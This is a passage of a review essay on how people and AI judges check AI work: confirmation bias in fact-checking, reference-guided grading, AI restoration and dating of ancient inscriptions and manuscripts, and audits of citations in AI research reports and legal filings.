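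Jain and colleagues also found that an AI rater and human raters did better together than either did alone when the AI's confidence determined how to combine their verdicts. This method requires the AI's confidence to track its accuracy. People can test whether it does in fact-checking, where enough questions have agreed answers.

The order in which people see an AI's answer and other evidence may also matter. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They then had about 20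 minutes to research the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The suggestions did not help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them, and neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Worse, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many participants took a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. One who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

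The problem of missing evidence arises here too, although no adviser is dishonest. The participants could look at any website except an AI chatbot, but the answer they had already seen still shaped what they looked for. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A system that misunderstands a question may also fail to suggest the sources that would expose the misunderstanding.

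Recchia's participants were not experts, and 20 minutes may have been too short for such hard questions. A practising lawyer would probably have done better on hearsay. But the comparison with Jain's experiment suggests that people who check AI work should look at the evidence before they see the AI's conclusion. Recchia's participants had given only a first estimate, without researching the question, and still became more confident in wrong answers. Neither experiment tested the order of presentation directly, so this advice is only a reasonable guess. It would also be hard to follow, because most people go to a chatbot for the conclusion.

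### AI judges with a reference answer

AI judges can give too much weight to the appearance of evidence. According to research cited in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an AI judge may prefer an answer with citations even when the citations are fabricated. A program that looks up each citation can remove the fabricated ones, but real citations can still make a bad answer look well researched.

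A common alternative is to give the judge the right answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an AI judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer it has to grade, and decides whether the graded answer is true or false. Several AI judges do this independently, and a vote combines their verdicts. Instead of having to know the subject, each judge only has to recognise whether two differently worded answers agree, which is much easier.

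In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested how much reference answers help AI judges by comparing the judges' grades with those of people who had marked 1,200 AI answers as correct or incorrect. The judges struggled to grade answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and an average over all the questions could hide this. Giving them a correct answer written by a person made them more reliable. A weaker judge with good human-written references agreed with people more often than a stronger judge with AI-written references.

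So having a person write a good answer key can help more than using a better judge. The result also fits Carro's explanation of when debate works, since a reference answer supplies the information that the judge lacks. An archivist could write references for a few hundred questions about the dates, authors and editions of Nazi children's books, and an AI judge could then grade any number of answers to them. The references would need careful checking, because the judge would repeat any error in them. If the archivist relied on the museum record that dates *Der Giftpilz* to 1935, the judge would mark the correct date, 1938, wrong every time.

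References work less well for the escalation question, where any answer key would contain only one scholar's reading. A historian could instead write a reference that lists the evidence about *Der Giftpilz* that any good essay should deal with, including the diary entry, the print run and the earlier children's reader. An AI judge could check an essay against that list without taking a side, and would also find omissions, which can't be found by checking only the essay's own citations. Two historians might still disagree about what belongs on the list, but probably less than they disagree about the book.

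## Tests on ancient texts with the answer withheld

Textual scholars can produce thousands of reference answers by hiding part of a surviving text. This is much easier than writing reference answers about *Der Giftpilz*, where an archivist has to find each answer first and may get it wrong. If a stone has the Greek word for "alliance", a researcher can hide six of its letters, ask a person or an AI system to supply them, and compare the guess with the stone. The same method works for a text's date and place of origin, if historians already know them.

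Editors who reconstruct a text from shared errors need several copies, but most inscriptions exist in only one. Where that copy is broken, editors rely on parallels, which are other texts with similar wording, and on what they know about the period. Tests can hide letters and measure how well people and machines restore them. A program can score these tests, which is rare in the humanities, but they can only use text that is already known.

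### How Ithaca fills a gap

Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, introduced Ithaca, a system from the AI company DeepMind for ancient Greek inscriptions. Their collection contained 78,608 texts. They kept those with catalogue numbers ending in 3 for the final test and those ending in 4 for tuning, and trained Ithaca on the rest. It works in four steps:

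1. The user types in the surviving text, with one dash for each missing letter. Ithaca represents each position both as a letter and as part of a word, because a broken word may still contain useful letters.
2. A neural network combines information from the whole text into a list of numbers for each position.
3. To restore the gap, Ithaca gives every possible letter a probability at each missing position. It fills in the letter with the highest probability first and then works through the others, keeping many alternatives open. The user sees the 20 most probable restorations.
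4. To place and date the text, Ithaca assigns probabilities to 84 regions of the ancient world and to each decade between 800 BC and AD 800.

For a six-letter gap in an Athenian inscription, Ithaca's top suggestion was συμμαχία ("alliance"), which was correct. Its other suggestions included ἐκκλησία ("assembly") and προξενία (a formal tie between a state and a foreigner). All three nouns have six letters before the ending -ία, so any of them would fit the space and the grammar. A historian who chose "assembly" would miss the reference to a treaty. Only the rest of the inscription can show which word is right.

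On the test inscriptions, Ithaca's first choice was exactly right 61.8% of the time, and its top 20 choices included the right answer 78.3% of the time. It named the right region for 70.8% of texts. Its dates were off by an average of 29.3 years, but the median error was only 3 years, so a minority of the dates must have been very wrong.

Two graduate students of ancient history also attempted some of the restorations. They had seven years of training and could search the inscriptions Ithaca had trained on. Working without Ithaca, they averaged 50 restorations in two hours and got 25.3% exactly right. With Ithaca's 20 suggestions for each gap, they got 71.7%, which was better than Ithaca alone, presumably because they could sometimes tell when its first choice was wrong. Assael and colleagues don't treat this as a contest between historians and machines, since the students were not yet established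 specialists. An expert with more than two or three minutes per gap might have done much better.

### When the withheld date is an opinion

The hidden letters in these tests come from the stone, but the hidden dates are usually historians' estimates. Most inscriptions don't state a date, so the catalogue gives a range that scholars have worked out from the content, the style or where the stone was found. Ithaca's error is zero if its average date falls anywhere in that range. For one inscription from Delos, the catalogue gives 300–250 BC and Ithaca's average was 273 BC, so its error would be zero even if the stone was cut in 298 BC. The score measures how far Ithaca's date is from scholarly opinion, which may be wrong.

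The catalogue still had the old, probably wrong, dates for a group of Athenian decrees. Historians used to date these decrees before 446 BC because they contain an old form of the letter sigma, written with three strokes instead of four. In 1990, researchers used photo-enhancement and laser scanning on one of them and confirmed a date of 418 BC rather than 458. Historians then gave several other decrees later dates too, which changed their view of when Athens began to treat its allies as subjects.

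Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees, trained Ithaca on the remaining texts and then used it to date the decrees. Its dates averaged 421 BC, and none was earlier than 433 BC. On average, the catalogue dates differed from the newer ones by 27 years, and Ithaca's differed by 5. A system that matched the catalogue would have got full marks from the usual scoring program despite getting the decrees' dates wrong. The result is good evidence that Ithaca can do more than repeat the labels it has seen. For most of the decrees, however, its dates are still judged against the view of the historians who favour the later dates.

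### Parallels that a historian can read

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Aeneas, a successor to Ithaca made for Latin and trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Aeneas restores and dates a text from its wording, and assigns it to one of 62 Roman provinces using the wording and, if there is one, a photograph. Unlike the original Ithaca, it was designed to work when the number of missing letters is unknown.

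Aeneas's most useful addition is its search for parallels. It turns each inscription into a list of numbers that summarises the inscription's wording, language, date and place. It then ranks the inscriptions in its collection by how close their numbers are to those of the text being studied, and a historian can read the closest matches.

For gaps of up to ten letters, the model's top 20 suggestions included the right restoration 73% of the time, or 58% when the length was not given. The model assigned 72% of texts to the right province, and its dates were on average within 13 years of the ranges historians had given.

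Twenty-three people, from master's students to professors, tested Aeneas on 60 inscriptions whose answers the researchers had withheld. They worked first alone, then with either the parallels or both the parallels and Aeneas's predictions. The table combines this study with the earlier one, which used different languages, texts and people, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Historians alone | System alone | Historians with the system |
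|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca: gaps restored exactly | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |
| Ithaca: letters wrong | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Aeneas: letters wrong | 39% | More than 21% | 21%, with its predictions |
| Aeneas: average error in dating | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years, with its parallels only |

The restoration figures for Aeneas come from ZME Science and the dating figures from The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*. The dating result is more relevant to anyone who wants AI answers to rest on sources. Historians given only a list of similar inscriptions came within a year of Aeneas's accuracy. With such a list, a historian can see why a date is likely and reject a parallel that doesn't fit, instead of taking the date on trust.

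The participants' confidence also rose by 44%, and they found the parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases. The rise in confidence is weak evidence on its own, because the people who researched GPT-4's answers online also became more confident when those answers were wrong.

The researchers also tried Aeneas on an altar from Mainz in Germany. *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a sceptical blog post, points out that the altar is undamaged and names the consuls of AD 211, so any student could date it exactly, whereas Aeneas estimated 214. The researchers created a gap by removing the words *loci pro* ("of this place, for") from a dedication to the guardian of the place for the health of the donor and his family. Aeneas ranked leaving the gap empty first and the correct words second.

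The closest parallel it found was another altar from Mainz, dedicated in 197 to the same goddesses by a man of the same rank. Both altars were dedicated on 15 July. The blogger thinks a student could have found the parallel by searching for a phrase, which is probably true of such a formulaic text. The second altar has *pro salute* ("for the health"), which supports restoring *pro*, but it doesn't mention a guardian of the place, so it doesn't support restoring *loci*. A reader can see this by comparing the two texts, but a score for the whole restoration would not show it.

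Aeneas, too, does best on formulaic phrases. Jason Colavito, a writer who tried it for The Debrief, removed about a third of a complete inscription from the first century AD. Aeneas got the style and approximate date right and filled in common words, but its names and numbers were "not even close". Historians may want exactly those details, since they learn little from a standard phrase. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, thinks restoration is probably the least useful of Aeneas's functions in practice, because a speculative restoration can mislead unwary readers whether a person or a machine proposes it. He expects the search for parallels to be much more useful.

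### Handwriting and copying errors

Radiocarbon dating can date a manuscript without relying on a historian's judgement. In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) used it on the Dead Sea Scrolls, ancient Jewish manuscripts that almost never carry a date. Palaeographers, who study old handwriting, had dated them mostly by letter shapes. The researchers trained a model called Enoch on 24 samples with radiocarbon dates. It measures the angles and shapes of the handwriting and learns how they changed over time.

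Enoch predicted the radiocarbon dates with an average error of about 30 years. The researchers then ran it on 135 undated scrolls, and palaeographers judged about four-fifths of its dates realistic. Radiocarbon is a very different standard from palaeographers' judgement because it doesn't depend on anyone's views on handwriting. However, it dates the parchment or papyrus rather than the writing, and 24 samples are few for several centuries of scribes. Palaeographers can deem a proposed date realistic much more easily than they can date the scroll independently and get the same answer. The two standards also partly conflict, because the radiocarbon dates and Enoch's estimates were often older than the dates palaeographers had traditionally given.

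Copying errors are harder to test because the correct reading can't be withheld if nobody has noticed the error. *Logion* (2023), from a project at Princeton University, describes a model that learns what an author's Greek is usually like, flags words that the author seems unlikely to have written, and suggests more probable ones. Its developers say it has found errors that philologists working on the same texts had missed.

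A philologist judged these suggestions. For *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024), an expert labelled each of 1,000 selected suspicious words as an error or not. Some of the errors came from modern printing or digitisation, and anyone can confirm those by checking the older book. If a medieval scribe's error appears in every surviving copy, the label records an expert's opinion, although a good one can be as convincing as Madvig's correction to Seneca.

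The Logion team notes that scribes sometimes simplified difficult expressions, which is a problem for a model that judges words by how probable they are. If a scribe replaced a rare word with a common one, the model will probably miss the error. Where the rare word survives, even a model that is very good at prediction may flag it and suggest the same simplification a careless scribe would have made. Editors have long known that scribes tended to simplify, and often prefer the harder reading for that reason.

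### One system, several scores

Two research groups retested Ithaca, and the results show how much an accuracy figure depends on the choice of gaps. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (*Stoicheia*, 2026) tested it on a new sample from its original test inscriptions and on six inscriptions that scholars edited only after its training. McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (*Apollo Restore*, 2026) used inscriptions from another collection and removed any that overlapped with Ithaca's data. Both groups had built rival systems, but they gave every system the same gaps.

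| Test | How often Ithaca's first choice matched |
|---|---|
| Original test, gaps of 1–10 letters | 61.8% |
| New sample of 3,000 gaps from the same test inscriptions | 63.0% |
| Six newly edited inscriptions | 48.4% |
| Another collection, gaps of 1–20 letters | 17.8% |
| Real gaps, compared with the editor's restoration | 19.4% |

The new sample confirms the published figure, so the original test was sound for the kind of gap it used. The lower scores arose because long gaps are harder and the groups prepared their texts differently. The six new inscriptions may also happen to be difficult.

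McGovern and colleagues argue that scores on earlier tests were too high because most of the gaps were short. In their own data, about 69% of gaps were one to three letters long, and experts usually fill those without help. They therefore give each gap length equal weight in the score. This criticism applies less to Ithaca's published score, because Assael and colleagues had already averaged by length, though only for gaps of up to ten letters.

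The newer systems do better on the same tests. Stoicheia got 74.5% on Ithaca's test inscriptions and 64.4% on the six new ones. Apollo Restore, a much larger model, got 24.8% on the inscriptions with gaps of up to 20 letters. It got 43.2% on everyday papyri such as receipts and letters, and 17.5% on literary papyri. Everyday documents repeat the same formulas more than philosophy or poetry does.

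General-purpose models have so far done worse than specialised ones in these tests. In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) found that Ithaca still substantially outperformed GPT-5, even when they gave GPT-5 similar examples to work from. McGovern and colleagues found that, on 200 gaps in papyri, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 15.1% of the time and Apollo Restore 44.7%. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the difference may now be smaller.

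The withheld answer must also be absent from the system's training data. Most Greek texts have long been in print, and a model trained on an edition may reproduce the missing words from memory. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland deal with this by training ten versions of Stoicheia, each without a different tenth of the literary texts. For any passage in their collection, a scholar can choose a version that was not trained on it. They admit that this version may still have been trained on an ancient commentary or a paraphrase, so they guarantee only that its training data did not include the exact words.

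### Gaps with no answer

Researchers usually hide letters at random, but real damage is not random. Stones break at the edges, which leaves text on only one side of the gap. Romans also chiselled the names of disgraced emperors off monuments, so the missing word may be a name, and Aeneas is less accurate at restoring names. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn against expecting their error rates to hold for an arbitrary damaged document.

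In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 Latin legal documents from medieval Bologna, which had never been public and so could not have been in any model's training data. Experts had confidently restored 3,133 of the gaps, because these were short or fell in standard legal phrases. For another 2,694, they could estimate the length but not supply the text. The median length was six characters for the restored gaps and nine for the others. An answer key made from editors' restorations therefore leaves out many of the gaps for which editors most need help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the restoration of these documents cannot be fully automated.

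The training data also includes editors' restorations, which are printed in square brackets. Historians call the mistake of treating restorations as if they were on the stone "history from square brackets". Assael and colleagues kept them in Ithaca's training texts to have more material. They argue that this isn't circular, because Ithaca only offers plausible suggestions for scholars to consider, as the editors did. That is a fair defence of Ithaca as an assistant, but a match between its suggestion and an editor's restoration is weak evidence that the restoration is right, because Ithaca may have learned the phrase from the same editor's work on other stones. McGovern and colleagues also filled in editors' restorations before training, but for testing they hid only letters that survive.

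For real gaps, the only available standards are the editor's restoration and expert opinion, and McGovern and colleagues used both. On everyday papyri, Apollo Restore's first choice matched the published restoration 63% of the time. Experts then compared the two versions blind, only in cases where they differed. They preferred the editor's version in 55.2% of these cases and Apollo Restore's in 16.0%, and judged the two equally good in 20.7%.

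McGovern and colleagues calculate from these results that the system was at least as good as the editor 77% of the time, by adding the 63% of cases that matched to 36.7% of the remaining 37%. Most of that 77% is therefore cases in which the system and the editor agreed. The experts did not compare these cases, and the shared answer could be wrong. McGovern and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts were judging plausibility rather than truth. A cipher offers a better check, because a wrong key usually turns the rest of the message into nonsense, while a wrong word in a gap can leave the rest of a text readable.

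Sometimes the rest of the document does show whether a restoration is right. McGovern and colleagues also gave experts a tax receipt from Roman Egypt that was missing the issuer's name but had been signed by a man called Germanos. Three of the four experts who worked without Apollo Restore failed to restore the name, while both experts who used the system restored it. Once somebody suggests "Germanos", a reader can confirm it from the signature.

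A philosophical papyrus from Herculaneum shows what happens when the document offers less help. The eruption of Vesuvius carbonised the roll in AD 79, and researchers read it in 2026 by unrolling it digitally. In one line the editors could read πο, then a gap, then ως and a verb meaning "we are by nature". Here are three ways to fill it:

| Restoration | Letters supplied | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
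| πο[νηρ]ῶς πεφύκαμεν | 3 | "we are by nature base" |
| πο[ικίλ]ως πεφύκαμεν | 4 | "we are by nature diverse" |
| πο[ιεῖν] ὡς πεφύκαμεν | 4 | "to do as is in our nature" |

The second and third restorations fit the same four spaces. Even the first might fit, since the Greek letter iota is narrow and the second has two of them. Scribes mostly wrote without gaps between words, so the spacing doesn't show whether there is one word here or two. The first two restorations are both adverbs and fit the same place in the sentence, but they would mean the philosopher held very different views, either that people were by nature base or that they were diverse.

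The editors had suggested the first and third restorations, but Apollo Restore ranked the second highest. The third fits badly with the sentence as the editors printed it, though they had noted that an earlier word might be τό rather than τά, a difference of one letter. When McGovern and colleagues entered τό instead, Apollo Restore ranked the third restoration highest. They examined the published images of the papyrus and concluded that τό was the more probable reading. Other papyrologists can check that letter against the same images and may disagree, but they have no record of the missing text against which to check the restoration.

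## Audits of citations in research reports and court filings

Anyone can open the web page or judgment that an AI system cites, so researchers have been able to audit the citations in AI-written research reports and legal documents. They have also planted errors to find out how many a careful reader or an AI judge would catch. Most of this work concerns whether the source supports the claim, the fourth check on a citation.

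### Working links and unsupported claims

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web many times and then writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130 and audited the reports. A simple program split each report into sentences and matched them to the pages they cited. The researchers then tested whether each link worked, and used an AI judge to decide whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives the results for six of the models.

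| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Checking that a few links lead to pages on the right topic therefore reveals little about whether the report is accurate. A working link can also lead to a bad source, as Waddington's link to a neo-Nazi edition did.

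The low scores don't mean that most of the unsupported claims were false. The AI judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. A reader would delete a claim that the page contradicts, but look for a better source for one that the page omits. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test made up of 3,396 claims about court decisions, distinguishes the two by labelling each claim as supported, refuted or not found. Some of its "not found" claims add a plausible detail that the decision leaves out, such as the length of a prison sentence.

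The audit method may have caused some of the failures. Before the relevance check, the program cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a cut for the factual check, but their published algorithm passes the same fetched text to both checks. If the factual check also used the shortened text, the judge would have failed every claim supported only by text further down the page. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, which might have exposed such a problem, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

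The program also had to estimate which sentences a citation covered. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model wrote four sentences of background and cited a page only for the fifth, the judge compared all five with that page. This is somewhat reasonable, because writers often use one citation for several sentences, but it penalises a model that cites only what needs a source.

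Onweller and colleagues then varied how much the agents could search. With at most 2 tool calls (searches or similar actions), the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the limit rose from 2 calls to 10.

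The researchers' explanation is that a model with many sources mixes them up and attaches facts to the wrong pages. This is plausible, but they didn't test alternatives. For example, an agent that has read more may write more sentences that combine several sources, and no single page would fully support those sentences. Under either explanation, a long list of sources isn't evidence that a report is well supported.

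### How far people and AI judges agree

Onweller's figures depend on the accuracy of the AI judge's verdicts on groundedness. If people can't agree on whether a source supports a claim, nobody can measure how often an AI judge gets it wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people agree, from a test of a university chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions for groundedness in the university's documents and for correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. They left four questions out of the groundedness scores because the chatbot had blocked them as malicious.

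The three raters gave the same groundedness score to 90% of the answers but the same correctness score to only 56%. A standard measure of agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.89 for groundedness and 0.69 for correctness. This gap is expected because a rater can check groundedness by comparing an answer with a few passages, but has to decide how complete an answer must be to count as correct.

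GPT-5.4 then graded the same answers. On a similar scale, its agreement with the human raters was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness, and it gave higher marks for correctness than they did. The order reversed when the researchers repeated the exercise with answers from a higher-precision version of the chatbot's model, with 0.39 for groundedness and 0.46 for correctness, so the first result is not enough to show that AI judges are more trustworthy on groundedness. The human raters' agreement with each other was also nearly the same on both measures this time, at 0.66 for groundedness and 0.64 for correctness.

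With about 40 answers in each comparison, a few changed scores can move these figures a lot. They can also look low when most answers deserve the same mark. In the first set-up, GPT-5.4 matched the raters' groundedness score exactly on 28 of 39 answers, yet its figure was only 0.40. The study gives some evidence that people agree more readily about groundedness than about truth, but it doesn't show the same for AI judges. Anyone who relies on an AI judge for groundedness still needs to test it on their own documents.

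### Specialists and planted errors

University exam rules are short and fairly clear, but a research report may depend on dozens of technical papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists can check such reports. They recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions in their own specialty, and AI agents produced reports on those questions. The students then chose the reports they felt most confident about checking.

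A quarter of the claims the students checked were hidden tests, whose answers the researchers already knew. To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports to imitate typical AI mistakes. For example, they attached a claim to the wrong paper, reversed cause and effect, or removed a qualification so that a narrow finding became a general one. For true claims, they chose narrow statements, such as a single statistic, and confirmed them against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims were tests.

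The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Since 120 of the claims contained a planted error, someone who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists scored lower because they accepted many of the false claims.

A score of 60.8% means the specialists gave 87 correct verdicts out of 143. If they were right about all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they were wrong about every true claim, which is very unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%. The real figure is probably close to 53%.

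This calculation assumes that any verdict other than "supported" counted as catching an error. The specialists could also answer "inconclusive" or "contradictory". Huang and colleagues merged these two labels when they scored AI fact-checkers, but they don't say whether they did the same for the specialists. If they required the exact label, some of the specialists' mistakes were only confusions between these two labels, and the specialists noticed more errors than the calculation suggests.

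The researchers' remedy is a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. The specialists' own verdicts form the first version of the answer key.
2. An AI fact-checker gives a verdict on every claim. Where it disagrees with the key, it has to submit its evidence and reasoning.
3. A specialist compares the AI's case with the reasons for the existing verdict, and changes the key only if the AI's case is stronger.
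4. The researchers score the AI against the revised key, and a stronger AI begins the next round.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Rejecting every claim would have scored only 84%, so the specialists can't have reached 90.9% just by becoming more suspicious. On the same assumption about labels, they must have been catching at least 107 of the 120 errors by the end.

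In the first audit, the AI alone was right about 73% of the test claims. Specialists working with the AI were right about 80.4%, which was better than either alone. The specialists accepted the AI's correction for 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and gave in for only 4 of the 23 where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

Recchia's freelancers, who researched GPT-4's answers online, did much worse. They were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Huang's specialists knew their subjects better and reached their own verdicts before they saw the AI's. Amazon's article about the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, suggests another reason for the difference. An expert who starts from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments.

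Some of the improvement may have come from looking again, because the specialists examined the same claims up to four times and no comparison group did so without an AI. Another weakness is that the procedure relies on disagreement between the specialist and the AI to reveal errors. In the first round, both were wrong about 16 of the 143 test claims. Where they had made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to reopen the question until a better AI was available.

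The revised key also isn't ground truth, because the systems under test contributed to it. Huang's own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, matched the key on 83.4% of claims when it ran on GPT-4.1, but its arguments had already changed some of the answers. The planted claims are a useful safeguard against this, because the researchers had fixed those answers beforehand. The best older fact-checking program scored 58.5%, about what it would have scored by marking every claim "supported".

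### Support by one source

Huang and colleagues object to audits that compare a claim only with its cited source. The source may be out of date, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the claim, and these audits miss claims that have no citation. Huang and colleagues therefore count a claim as supported only if at least one source supports it and no equally or more credible source contradicts it. Under this rule, the museum record that misdates *Der Giftpilz* to 1935 wouldn't be enough to support that date, though it would have satisfied Onweller's factual check.

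This brings in the fifth check, on whether a source is reliable and representative, and makes the work much harder, because somebody has to find the other sources and decide which are more credible. Public health specialists may largely agree on how to rank a small trial against a large one, but when historians disagree about a diary, they often disagree about how far to believe it.

The 90.9% figure also comes from easier material than the rule covers. The researchers had checked the true test claims against the sources those claims cited, and created the false ones by inserting a known mistake. The result is good evidence that specialists with AI help can find such mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can judge what a whole body of research supports, because the researchers could not know the answers to claims of that kind in advance.

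### Real cases and false descriptions

The objection matters even more in law, where a source can support a sentence and still have no authority. In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the American market, and graded the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). These tools search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The companies disputed the findings and have since replaced the tools, so the percentages do not describe their current products.

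Magesh and colleagues' account of misgrounded citations is still useful. In one of their examples, an answer correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because to catch the error a reader has to open the case, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim.

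They also call a citation misgrounded when the source comes from the wrong jurisdiction or is no longer good law, even if its words match the claim. For example, the LexisNexis tool described a California decision on car searches as good law and cited the later case that had overruled it. A grader who checked only whether the words matched might well have missed the error, since a court usually describes a rule before rejecting it.

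Similar mistakes still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. All the cases cited in the brief were real. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's view that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", because a lawyer has to verify what they contain.

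Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, complained of invented quotations in the other side's brief. The opposing lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a new version, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that compares quotations with judgments would have caught the errors in the first version but not those in the second, which had no quotations left to compare.

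*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, matches each kind of mistake to the check that can catch it. Looking up the citation exposes an invented case. Finding a misdescribed case requires a careful read of the judgment. Finding one that is no longer law requires a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. A brief with perfect citations could still give away a point the client needed, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

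### Five kinds of error in legal briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how well AI systems can check citations. The three Princeton researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, which they verified by hand. The resulting test, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts and five kinds of error.

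GPT-5 could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of judgments, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table gives its recall, the share of planted errors it found. The first set of figures comes from the team's blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the second from the June 2026 paper.

| Error | What is wrong | Recall, blog post | Recall, paper |
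|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The reference leads to no case | 100% | More than 80% |
| Mismatched name | The reference belongs to a different case | 97.1% | More than 80% |
| Misquotation | One or two words of a quotation are different | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | The case is right but the page number is wrong | 18.2% | 52.8% |

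GPT-5 did worst on wrong page numbers, which should be among the easiest errors to find because checking them takes no legal knowledge. It did poorly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the judgments that the AI systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 did better in the paper than in the blog post, but Liu and colleagues still say that no model could reliably find these errors because of limited access to sources.

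A check that is mechanical in principle can fail because the checker's record is incomplete. Historians often work with worse records than lawyers do, and an AI transcription that omits a line of a manuscript without noting the gap would mislead anyone who later used it to check a quotation.

Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 often searched elsewhere before deciding.

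Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors in the paper's test, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, run through the coding tool Claude Code, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. A lawyer about to sign a brief might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors, while a court clerk with hundreds of briefs to screen might not have time to check so many false alarms. The AI systems also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a reference to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

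GPT-5's recall on misrepresentation, 83% or 84%, is the most relevant figure for anyone who wants an AI judge to decide whether a source supports a claim. It is encouraging but may overstate GPT-5's ability. The researchers planted these errors by changing a statement of what a court had decided until it was wrong. In real briefs, lawyers also stretch a case slightly beyond what the court decided, and other lawyers may disagree about whether they have gone too far. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to the mix of errors in real filings.

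### How many filings contain invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. On 23 November 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases worldwide. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported about 712.

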